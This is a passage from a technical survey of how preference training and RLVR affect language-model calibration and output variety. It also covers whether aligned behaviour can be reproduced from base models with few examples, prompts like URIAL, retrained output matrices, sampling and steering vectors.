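The fine-tuning method trains a rank-128 adapter on the same 3,000 questions with their correct answers. It cut OLMo 2's calibration error on ARC-Challenge to 0.023, compared with 0.116 after temperature scaling. Accuracy on the original sources rose by one to four percentage points, and GPT-4 preferred the models' responses to those of a standard baseline about as often as before. So these models can write responses that judges prefer without being overconfident.

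On questions from the same sources, a single temperature gave lower class-wise ECE than fine-tuning for all four models (0.034 against 0.058 for Llama-3.1-Tulu). Class-wise ECE is a stricter measure that checks the probabilities of all four answer letters.

### Calibratable and non-calibratable regimes

Xiao and colleagues also offer a theory of when a model can reach zero calibration error without losing accuracy. Their threshold is the highest accuracy among all models with zero calibration error. Models below it are in the calibratable regime, where this is possible, and models above it are in the non-calibratable regime, where some calibration error must remain. They conclude that aligned models usually start in the calibratable regime and that heavy fine-tuning can push them into the non-calibratable one.

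The evidence for the second regime comes from training on the text of the questions as well as the answers. This raised Llama-3.1-Tulu's accuracy from 62% to 90%, with a calibration error of 0.088. Adding a strong penalty for miscalibration cut the error to 0.018, but accuracy fell to 44%. Training with the penalty alone brought the error almost to zero, but the model was guessing.

The threshold can't be a hard limit on conf-ECE, though. Replacing every confidence of the 90% accurate model with 0.90 would reduce the calibration error to zero without changing any answers. The trade-off is real for their training procedure, but other procedures may not have it.

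### A temperature from the wrong data

In August 2026, four of the same researchers returned to these models in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and took a less favourable view of temperature scaling. For each model, the team fitted one temperature on multiple-choice questions like those in the test and another on Alpaca, then tried both on the multiple-choice test.

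| Model | Error before | T from matched questions | Error after | T from Alpaca | Error after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu | 0.178 | 2.18 | 0.022 | 0.53 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 1.42 | 0.029 | 0.85 | 0.095 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 1.98 | 0.059 | 1.48 | 0.061 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 6.44 | 0.056 | 2.00 | 0.274 |

A single temperature fitted on matched questions removed nearly all of Llama-3.1-Tulu's calibration error. A temperature fitted on Alpaca made that model's calibration worse than no correction. For OLMo 2, the two temperatures worked about equally well.

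If preference training had raised all of a calibrated model's probabilities to the same power, as in the simplest case of the typicality argument, that power would be the right temperature everywhere, and both fits should give that value. For Llama-3.1-Tulu, the fitted temperatures were 2.18 on exam questions and 0.53 on general instructions, on opposite sides of 1. Taken at face value, this means training made the model overconfident on exam questions and underconfident on general instructions, which uniform sharpening cannot do.

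The result is weaker than it looks, because Jin and colleagues don't say how they scored Alpaca when they fitted the temperatures. For a different method, they mention turning Alpaca into multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A and the wrong ones were trivial. If the temperatures came from questions like those, a value below 1 wouldn't be surprising, since a model that gets nearly everything right should be more confident. Fitting both temperatures on the base models would also help, because if they differed there too, preference training wouldn't be the reason.

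The two papers also report different results on matched data. For Llama-3.1-Tulu, the fitted temperature leaves a calibration error of 0.113 in Xiao and colleagues' paper and 0.022 in Jin and colleagues' later one, which doesn't explain the gap. Jin and colleagues fitted T to make the correct answers as probable as possible, and their test set includes ARC-Challenge. Xiao and colleagues fitted T to minimise the calibration error itself, so their error should be the lower one. Their search may have got stuck at a poor value, because calibration error jumps as answers move from one bin to another, but this is a guess.

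Even the uncorrected errors differ between the two papers. Vicuna's is 0.142 in one and 0.058 in the other, and Mistral's is 0.201 and 0.335, respectively. When Jin and colleagues ran the earlier paper's fine-tuning method on matched questions, the error stayed near 0.24 for all four models, perhaps because they used a learning rate 20 times higher. Differences of a few hundredths between papers mean very little here.

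Another experiment suggests why a single temperature doesn't fully correct overconfidence. Jin and colleagues trained Mistral together with a learned temperature, then repeated the training with a separate temperature and offset for every token in the vocabulary. The error was 0.314 with the single temperature and 0.082 with the separate temperatures and offsets. They think this is because the model's overconfidence differs between answer letters, and a single temperature can't move probability from one letter to another as an offset can. But accuracy also fell from 59.9% to 51.6%, so the second version changed the model's answers as well as its confidence.

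### A temperature for every token

*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lets the temperature vary with the context. The method adds a small network that computes a temperature for the next token from the model's last hidden state. This temperature still can't change the order of the candidate tokens at any given position.

Xie and colleagues trained their per-token temperature method on general instructions and tested it on other tasks. On MMLU, the calibration error of Llama 2 7B Chat was 0.298 without correction, 0.270 with one temperature and 0.125 with a temperature for each token. On TriviaQA, the figures were 0.221, 0.187 and 0.069. Xie and colleagues point out that most tokens in a response have nothing to do with facts. A single temperature fitted on all of them mostly reflects the model's confidence in connecting words.

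The adaptive temperature's improvement over a single temperature is only partly evidence that RLHF sharpened some tokens more than others, because the experiment also changed the loss. The single temperature was trained with the ordinary next-token loss, while the adaptive version used a special loss that pushes the model towards uniform probabilities wherever its top guess was wrong. With the ordinary loss, the adaptive version reached 0.226. Letting the temperature vary therefore accounted for 0.044 of the improvement, and the other 0.101 came with the new loss. The fair comparison would be a single temperature trained with the same special loss.

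The correction can be fairly small. The best version used a full transformer layer, which has about 200 million parameters in this model, but a linear function of the hidden state with about 4,100 parameters still reduced the error to 0.140. A steering vector at one layer is about the same size, so correcting overconfidence may take few parameters even when a single temperature isn't enough.

The added network might improve calibration without undoing what RLHF did. It could learn to recognise questions that the model tends to get wrong, which would improve calibration even in a model trained without RLHF.

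The gain is also easy to overrate. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a confidence and the outcome, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. On MMLU it fell from 0.313 to 0.295 with one temperature and to 0.227 with the adaptive version. The model was right 47.4% of the time, and assigning that confidence to every answer would have scored 0.249, which is better than the single temperature and close to the adaptive version.

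### Confidence in words, and over meanings

In 2023, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues proposed getting calibrated confidence scores from models trained on human feedback by asking the models to state their confidence, instead of reading it from token probabilities. If the stated scores were well calibrated, poorly calibrated token probabilities would matter less.

Preference training also affects the confidence that models state as a number. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to answer a set of commonsense questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The scores varied widely before preference training, but nearly all were high after either RLHF or DPO.

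Leng and colleagues traced this overconfidence to the reward. They added a high confidence score to one copy of each response and a low score to another, then had reward models rate both. The models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when the response was bad. The researchers then retrained a reward model to rate high confidence above low confidence on good responses, and the reverse on bad ones. RLHF with this model gave a calibration error on GSM8K maths problems 6.4 percentage points lower than ordinary RLHF did, and accuracy 2.7 points higher.

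Raising the temperature is a poor way to correct this kind of overconfidence. If the most likely score is 9, it stays the most likely at every temperature. The stated scores vary more at higher temperatures, but the extra variation may be unrelated to whether the answer is right.

A third option is to group answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many responses to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction-trained models were not reliably so.

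Nakkiran and colleagues use the pretraining loss to explain why base models are calibrated. Suppose a base model were 70% confident in its answers to a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from its most likely answer on those questions, and pretraining should find such an easy change. But the model can only make this change if its hidden state already carries information, before the first word, about which answer it is likely to give. When a model reasons step by step, the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't written yet. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that step-by-step reasoning would break calibration even in base models, and their experiments confirmed it.

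Some aligned models still do fairly well by this measure. Jin and colleagues applied a version of it to their four models, with 20 responses to each of 300 trivia questions. Mistral's error was 0.074, compared with 0.335 on multiple-choice letters, and Llama-3.1-Tulu's was 0.051, compared with 0.178. Vicuna's error rose from 0.058 on letters to 0.142 over meanings. The trivia questions were few and differed from the multiple-choice ones, but for the two DPO models with the worst letter probabilities, how much their answers vary still seems to carry a good deal of information about confidence.

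### Training with verifiable rewards

RLVR is a good place to look for the damage that Kadavath and colleagues warned about. Suppose that for one type of question, the evidence available to the model makes answer A right 60% of the time and B right 40%, and each right answer earns one point. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time averages 0.52 points, while one that always answers A averages 0.60. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes more generally that maximising average reward can put most of a model's probability on single outputs, and that RLVR encourages models to guess when they are uncertain.

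Training like this can cause overconfidence that one temperature can't correct. Suppose it raises the probability of A to 99% both on those questions and on another type where A is right 90% of the time. Restoring 60% on the first type takes a temperature of 11.3, and restoring 90% on the second takes 2.1. Because the model's probabilities are now identical on both types, we can't use them to determine which temperature a question needs.

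Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that RLVR makes models far too confident in wrong answers. They argue that the weight changes that improve accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error, and they get better results by training accuracy and calibration separately. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds a reward for agreement among a model's correct answers and for disagreement among its wrong ones.

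Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident or underconfident, depending partly on the reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes some rewards that favour overconfidence and others that favour underconfidence, and models trained on them tended to develop the matching bias.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models state confidences in such a narrow range that reinforcement learning rarely samples other values to reward. The paper widens the range with supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

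All of these change the training, which is a much bigger intervention than fitting a temperature. It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from RLVR itself, because these models reason before they answer, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning harms calibration in base models too. A fair comparison would let the base model reason as well.

### Temperature and variety

If preference training only sharpened a model's probabilities, a higher temperature would also restore the variety of its outputs. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested this by comparing the Llama 3.1 base model with four aligned versions at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

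In their simplest test, West and Potts asked models for a random integer from 0 to 10. The base models' choices were fairly even, while the aligned models strongly favoured 7 and were roughly ten or more times further from uniform. Sharpening could explain this, because 7 was already the base models' most common choice. If a base model gave 7 a probability of 15% and the other ten numbers 8.5% each, raising these to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 100% would bring 7 to 49%. The right temperature would undo that sharpening, but West and Potts report that the problem persisted when they used temperature to account for the difference in entropy, a measure of how spread out the choices are.

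The models also played games against an opponent with access to their probabilities, where a predictable player loses. The scores below are for the 70-billion-parameter models and show the percentage of rounds they won minus the percentage they lost.

| Version of Llama 3.1 70B | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| After SFT (Tulu) | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| After SFT and DPO (Tulu) | −34.0 | −30.2 |
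| Meta's aligned model | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for a third of the Tulu model's fall up to the DPO stage in rock paper scissors, and for more than half in hide and seek. Preference training clearly makes the models more predictable, but supervised fine-tuning does too.

The rock-paper-scissors games provide better evidence against uniform sharpening than the scores do. The aligned models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no such consistent pattern. Raising all the probabilities to the same power would make a model more predictable overall, but it wouldn't create a new dependence on who won the last round. A temperature that suited the model after a loss would be too low after a win.

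Higher temperatures also cause a problem in longer texts. Calibration tests usually use only the probabilities of four answer letters, but a model writing freely can pick any token in its vocabulary. Suppose the only sensible next token has a probability of 99%, and 10,000 senseless ones share the other 1% equally. At T = 2.5, the senseless tokens together get almost 98%. A temperature that works well on an exam could therefore turn an essay into gibberish.

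This wouldn't happen if training had raised all the base model's next-token probabilities to the power 2.5, because sampling at temperature 2.5 would then produce text like the base model's. Sampling a few paragraphs at the fitted temperature is therefore a quick test of the sharpening theory, and a much stricter one than a calibration curve.

### The answers don't change

In Jin and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-Tulu got 66.8% of the questions right before any correction, and the same share with both the good temperature and the bad one, because temperature never changes the top answer. A temperature that works across several kinds of question without refitting shows that the model's confidence was wrong in a regular way that one number can describe, but it can't show whether training changed the answers.

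That leaves room for very large changes. A base model and an aligned model could each get 62% of a set of questions right and be perfectly calibrated after a temperature correction, yet give different answers to 76% of the questions. This would happen if each were right wherever the other was wrong. The correction would still look successful on every calibration measure.

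## Reproducing aligned behaviour with a few examples, a prompt or a new output layer

A temperature can't change a model's top answer, so it can't turn a base model into an assistant. Researchers have instead tried a thousand training examples, a fixed prompt, and a retrained output matrix. All three methods start from the base model, so they are reproduction tests.

### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis is that almost all of a model's knowledge and abilities come from pretraining, and alignment only selects the format it uses with people. From this they drew the testable prediction that a rather small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

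"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference training. The researchers took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200, and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts were varied, but the responses were all written in the style of a helpful assistant.

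Crowd workers compared the result, LIMA, with assistants from early 2023 on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These figures include ties, so raters strictly preferred GPT-4 57% of the time. The other assistants also had different base models, so LIMA's advantage over DaVinci003 might come as much from LLaMA's pretraining as from the 1,000 examples. Comparing LIMA with a fully aligned version of the same LLaMA would have been a cleaner test.

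Two smaller experiments support the hypothesis more directly. Training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on up to 16 times as much Stack Exchange data didn't improve the helpfulness scores ChatGPT gave its responses. When the researchers added 30 conversations to LIMA's training data, the share of excellent replies in ten test chats rose from 45% to 76%. Because so few examples were enough, the model probably already had most of the ability to converse well.

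### Why ratings favour style

Almost any large model has learned enough to give parenting advice or a recipe. The differences a rater sees between two such responses are often in tone, structure and length, which take less effort to notice than a wrong step in a calculation.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that a model can be rated much higher than another while being much less accurate at maths. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths copy 46.5%. GPT-4o, given the judging prompt from the LIMA paper, preferred the LIMA copy's responses 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time.

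The maths copy had learned to write in GSM8K's terse format of sub-questions and sums, which probably made the judge less likely to choose its answers. The judge did favour the more accurate model on questions that required combining two facts, preferring it 57% of the time and the LIMA copy 20%. Human raters might also have checked the sums more carefully than GPT-4o did. Still, LIMA's good ratings are evidence about how its responses read, and only weak evidence about what it can do.

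### Comparing the models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared the models' token predictions instead of rating their responses. They generated an aligned model's answer to a question by always taking the most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's next token.

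Across 1,000 instructions, Llama 2 7B and its chat version had the same top token at 77.7% of positions. The chat model's top token was among the base model's top three at 92.2% of positions and ranked lower at the other 7.8%. Such lower-ranked tokens were also rare in two pairs whose aligned model had only supervised fine-tuning, so the pattern isn't specific to preference training.

The low-ranked tokens mostly related to style or safety: "Hello", "Thank", "However", "Remember", the number that opens a list, and words that begin a refusal, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The models usually agreed on names and facts. They also differed less as the response went on, and the effects of safety training in particular are concentrated in the first few tokens.

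This is good evidence for a change confined to few output tokens, but the base model is given the aligned model's text at every step, so the approach to the question is already set. Generating on its own, the base model might diverge at the first word and never return to that approach.

Counting positions also gives every token the same weight. In a 250-token response, 7.8% is about 20 tokens, enough to turn an answer into a refusal or a correct sum into a wrong one. Other differences hardly matter, such as when the chat model called the creators of Superman comic book "artists" where the base model's first choice was "writers".

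The 77.7% agreement also needs a baseline. Much of any fluent text is predictable, so two unrelated base models given the same response would agree at many positions too. The useful figure is how much more often a base model agrees with its own aligned version than with an unrelated model.

### A fixed prompt

Lin and colleagues then tried to produce the aligned style with a fixed 1,011-token prompt called URIAL. It opens with general instructions to be helpful, honest and safe, followed by three questions with model answers. The answers greet the user, use numbered points where suitable, and close politely. One declines a request for ways to torture a friend who stole money.

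GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template, 4.33 with URIAL and 4.47 in its chat version, so the prompt closed about nine tenths of the gap. For the 70B model, URIAL scored 4.74 and the chat version 4.67. When people compared the 70B responses on 100 instructions, they rated 75% of the pairs as ties and preferred URIAL in 16.5% and the chat model in 8.4%.

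Because there were so many ties, the instructions may have been too easy to reveal differences between the models. Lin and colleagues accept that training may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

Results were less favourable on harder tests. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* In this benchmark, GPT-4 scores a model's first response and its response to a follow-up question, each out of 10.

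| Model | URIAL: first turn | URIAL: second turn | Aligned: first turn | Aligned: second turn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL had the higher first-turn score only for the first two models, both of which were in the original study. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the first-turn score rose by 0.10 with URIAL and by 1.59 with Meta's own alignment. Meta's newer alignment evidently produced improvements that this prompt couldn't.

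Some of the gap between the prompted base model and the aligned model comes from the choice of prompt. URIAL's examples are all single exchanges, and extending them to two turns raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn MT-Bench score from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the aligned version. Zhao and colleagues also searched for extra examples that improved the first-turn score, which raised it from 6.95 to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the aligned version. But they chose those examples by their effect on MT-Bench, so the improvement may be smaller on other tests. Adding good examples at random stopped helping after 10 to 30.

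A failed reproduction test therefore shows only that one particular correction wasn't enough. A successful test can also mislead, because something other than the correction may be responsible. Lin and colleagues always took the most likely token and penalised repetition, and much of URIAL's apparent success came from these settings. With them and no examples, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns, compared with 7.00 with URIAL and 8.06 for the aligned model.

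The aligned Mistral scored about the same at every temperature, while the base model scored much worse at higher temperatures. We would expect this if alignment had sharpened the probabilities. But sharpening can't be the whole effect, because the base model still scored 1.45 points below the aligned one when it always took the most likely token.

The examples seem to help mostly by showing the model the form an answer should take. When Zhao and colleagues removed the three questions from the prompt and kept only the answers, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell only slightly, from 6.95 to 6.83. Pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered it to 5.69.

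### Training only the output matrix

A prompt can influence every layer of the model, but Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, restricted the correction to the output matrix, the model's last step. They call whatever this step can learn "superficial knowledge".

They froze the base model's layers and its output matrix $W_b$, and trained a change $\Delta W$ to that matrix. At each position $t$, the corrected model's logits are

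$$\hat z_t=(W_b+\Delta W)\,h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the base model's final hidden state. The aligned model reads the same text and gives its own next-token probabilities $P_t$. Training then adjusts $\Delta W$ to minimise

$$\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P_t\,\|\,\text{softmax}(\hat z_t)\bigr)$$

Chen and colleagues trained the corrected model to imitate the aligned model's probabilities rather than learn from written answers, to avoid adding knowledge that the aligned model didn't have.

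They used about 3,100 questions from four datasets and tested on other questions from the same four. The datasets were GSM8K (maths), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), AdvBench (harmful requests) and ToxiGen (prompts that may draw out toxic language). The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B, including a version fine-tuned on LIMA's examples.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Maths accuracy | True and informative answers | Harmful responses | Toxicity |
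|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base | 0.037 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Base with URIAL | 0.049 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Base tuned on LIMA's data | 0.058 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Base with new output matrix | 0.140 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Aligned (chat) | 0.230 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The new output matrix removed all the harmful and toxic output, and recovered 94% of the improvement on TruthfulQA and 53% of the improvement in maths. The TruthfulQA and AdvBench tests had only 100 questions each, so the remaining gap on TruthfulQA is two questions. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it recovered 67% of the improvement on TruthfulQA and 62% in maths. It recovered only about 25% of the maths improvement for Mistral and about 38% for Qwen.

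The safety result doesn't show that the new output matrix reproduces the aligned model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Every request in AdvBench is harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The test would also need harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

Although the correction changes only the last step and acts on one token at a time, it improves maths because each token the model generates becomes part of the input for later ones. Once the new matrix makes the model open with "To find the total cost", the frozen layers process those words and continue in the same manner.

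One of Chen and colleagues' examples shows a limit of the new output matrix. Someone buys 3 dozen donuts at \$68 a dozen, 2 dozen mini cupcakes at \$80 a dozen and 6 dozen mini cheesecakes at \$55 a dozen. The base model adds the three prices per dozen and answers \$203. With the new output matrix, it correctly calculates \$204, \$160 and \$330 for the three items but gives the total as \$894. The aligned model writes the same three amounts and adds them correctly to \$694.

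When the base model was given the aligned model's solution up to the total, its top choice for the first digit was 8, not 6. The output matrix can only use what is in the hidden state at that position. If the layers haven't computed the sum, or have stored it in a form that a single matrix can't extract, no change to the matrix will reliably produce the right digit. Lin and colleagues' method would count this as one differing token among many, even though it determines whether the answer is right.

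In another problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The corrected model did the arithmetic correctly but ignored "three times a week" and answered 180 metres, while the aligned model got the right answer, 540.

The method is simple in form, but Llama 2 7B's output matrix has about 131 million entries, nearly 2% of the model's parameters. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the method on Olmo 3 7B, it produced neither short programs nor high accuracy.

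### Moving the change to another model

Chen and colleagues also tried the correction on models it wasn't trained for. An output matrix trained on one model's hidden states doesn't work on another's, which may differ in size and meaning. But Llama 2 models of different sizes share a vocabulary, so they trained a matrix that takes the base model's logits as input and predicts how the aligned model's logits differ from them. They kept only the highest logits and set the rest to zero, because the low ones were mostly noise that didn't transfer between models.

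They trained this matrix on the 7-billion-parameter pair and attached it to the 13-billion-parameter base model. Harmful responses fell from 80% to zero. The TruthfulQA score rose from 0.23 to 0.55, as high as with an output matrix trained for the larger model. Maths accuracy rose from 0.066 to 0.168, compared with 0.226 with the larger model's own matrix and 0.324 for the larger model's chat version.

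This is better evidence of a shared style than the first experiment, because a change that works on two models can't depend on the quirks of one. The larger model also gained more in maths from the same matrix than the smaller one did (0.102 against 0.074), which suggests that the matrix changed how the model answered, while the arithmetic came from the base model. However, a full matrix from logits to logits has about a billion entries when the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

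The same kind of matrix largely restored safe behaviour in a model that had lost it through fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on a dataset that has no openly harmful content but is known to break safety training, and the model's rate of harmful responses on AdvBench rose from zero to 96%. Adding the matrix lowered the rate to 8%, while accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 46.6% to 45.6%. The URIAL prompt lowered the harmful response rate only to 93%.

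The researchers trained the matrix to make a base model refuse, and it might do the same for a model that had lost its refusals in any other way, without reversing the damage. Restoring refusals with the matrix therefore wouldn't show that the fine-tuning had damaged only the style of the responses.

### More examples and new facts

Raghavendra and colleagues' main objection to the hypothesis is that performance doesn't level off after a few examples. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on sets of increasing size and measured accuracy on standard benchmarks. The results followed a power law:

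$$P=a\,D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is accuracy in percent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model and task. For Llama 3 8B in maths, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66. The formula then gives 36% accuracy with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with 7,500. Ten times as many examples multiply accuracy by 1.35.

The gains were much smaller on some other tasks. For the same model, using ten times as many examples multiplied the score by only 1.10 on coding and, with one of the two datasets tested, by 1.12 on instruction following.

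This doesn't really contradict the plateau in the LIMA paper, where ChatGPT scored helpfulness. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes and found that formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling. Models learn style quickly, so ratings that mostly reflect style should level off early.

They also tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended and wrote two questions about each. One asked for the fact directly, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other required a further step, such as naming that artist's father. They taught the new events to both the base model and a copy they had already fine-tuned on multi-step questions, and compared the two.

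| Correct answers out of 100 | Direct | With a further step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base model | 8 | 12 |
| Base model, fine-tuned on the events | 65 | 37 |
| Base model, event in the prompt | 49 | 34 |
| Reasoning copy | 32 | 27 |
| Reasoning copy, fine-tuned on the events | 81 | 55 |
| Reasoning copy, event in the prompt | 86 | 71 |

The direct scores after fine-tuning partly reflect memorisation, since the training data included those questions. But both models also improved a lot on the further-step questions, which are a fairer test, so fine-tuning can teach new facts.

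Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that training on reasoning helps a model absorb new knowledge. Their results support this when the event is in the prompt, where the copy trained on reasoning gained 44 points and the base model gained 22. Fine-tuning on the events produced similar gains of 28 and 25 points, which don't support the conclusion. The reasoning copy still scored much higher after this fine-tuning, mainly because it had scored higher before it.

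None of this refutes the hypothesis as Zhou and colleagues worded it. They said that models learn "almost entirely" in pretraining, which describes how alignment usually turns out and allows for fine-tuning that deliberately teaches facts. The steady improvement in maths is harder to reconcile with their corollary that few examples are enough. But as Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge, the extra examples may have made the model better at applying reasoning it already had. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, not preference training.

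### Sampling from a sharpened base model

Sampling more carefully from a base model can show whether it already has an ability. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du did this without training, prompt examples or an answer checker. They aimed to sample each complete response $y$ with probability proportional to $p(y)^4$, where $p(y)$ is the base model's probability of giving that response.

Their sampler repeatedly rewrites a draft from a random position onwards. If the base model does the rewriting at its ordinary temperature, the probability of keeping the new version $y'$ instead of the old version $y$ is

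$$\min\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{p(y')}{p(y)}\right)^{3}\right\}$$

The exponent is 3 rather than 4 because the base model already proposes likely rewrites more often. The sampler always keeps a rewrite that is more likely than the old text, and keeps a rewrite that is half as likely one time in eight. In practice, Karan and Du generated rewrites at a low temperature, adjusted the acceptance rule to match, and built up each response in blocks of 192 tokens.

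They compared this with the same base models after RLVR on the training problems of the MATH dataset. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B with one response per question. The last column is the length-adjusted percentage of general requests on which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's response to one from GPT-4.

| Method | Maths (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) | General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
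|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.05 |
| Low temperature for each token | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.29 |
| Sharpened whole responses | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.59 |
| After RLVR | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.62 |

In maths, sharpening whole responses recovered 86% of the gain in this model's score from RLVR, and lowering the temperature, a single number, recovered 54%. Sharpening whole responses beat RLVR in coding, but that is an easier comparison because RLVR used only maths problems.

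The exact shares depend on a baseline that may be wrong. For ordinary sampling, the paper lists the same coding score and the same science score for two Qwen models, which looks like a copying error. Their maths scores are also nearly the same, at 49.6% and 49.8%, although one of the models specialises in maths.

A higher score on single attempts after RLVR therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned to solve new problems. The base model also gave very high probability to the responses produced after RLVR, which fits the idea that training concentrated the model on solutions it could already produce. But the sampler generated nearly nine times as many tokens per response, so RLVR did at least greatly reduce the computation needed to reach those solutions. These were also small training runs on one set of maths problems. Longer training on a wider range of tasks might teach a model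 things that no amount of sampling would find.

We can conclude much less about preference training. On general requests, the sampler raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by only 1.5 points. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which had already been instruction-trained, scored 14.8 with ordinary sampling. The two models differ in other ways, but sharpening a base model doesn't seem to turn it into a good assistant.

This is because sharpening favours responses that are already likely under the base model. In maths, those are often the correct ones. But a polite refusal, or an answer of the right length for the person asking, may be unlikely under the base model even if it is a good response. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) describes a follow-up method that multiplies the sharpened probabilities by an external reward, which would avoid this problem. However, the method needs a reward model, and in preference training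 the reward model contains the human judgements.

### The same behaviour from different weights

The URIAL prompt gives Llama 2 7B much of the style of its chat version without changing any weights, although developers changed the weights to make the chat version. A successful reproduction test therefore shows what the base model could already do with some help, but not how training changed the weights.

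Chen and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation. A new output matrix can make the base model refuse harmful requests, but the chat model's refusals may come from its earlier layers. Putting the base model's output matrix back into the chat model would help test this. If the chat model still refused, the changes in its earlier layers would be enough to produce refusals.

The experiments also provide little evidence about preference training in particular, because LIMA had none and the Llama 2 chat models had both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. A better experiment would take a model that had finished supervised fine-tuning and train only its output matrix to imitate the same model after DPO. Olmo 3's developers released checkpoints from both stages, so anyone with the computing power could run this test.

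## Steering vectors that add or remove the effect of training

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) claim in *D-STEER* that a single steering vector accounts for nearly everything DPO does, even though it is a far smaller correction than a new output matrix. They say that DPO shifts every hidden state in almost the same direction, and that subtracting this shift nearly restores the base model. They conclude that DPO teaches a model to behave as if it held certain values without changing what it believes.

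If they are right, DPO is shallow in two senses: it moves hidden states in only a few directions, and it can be undone by setting only a few parameters.

### The case for a single vector

Raina and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 7B with DPO on two public sets of preference data, one from the OpenAssistant project and one from Anthropic. They then gave the base model and the trained model the same new prompts. For each prompt $i$, they subtracted the base model's final-layer hidden state from the trained model's, and they averaged the differences over all $N$ prompts:

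$$v^\star=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h^{(i)}_{\text{DPO}}-h^{(i)}_{\text{base}}\bigr)$$

The cosine similarity between a single prompt's shift and this average peaked between 0.92 and 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. In a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and measures how much of the shifts lies along each, the second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first.

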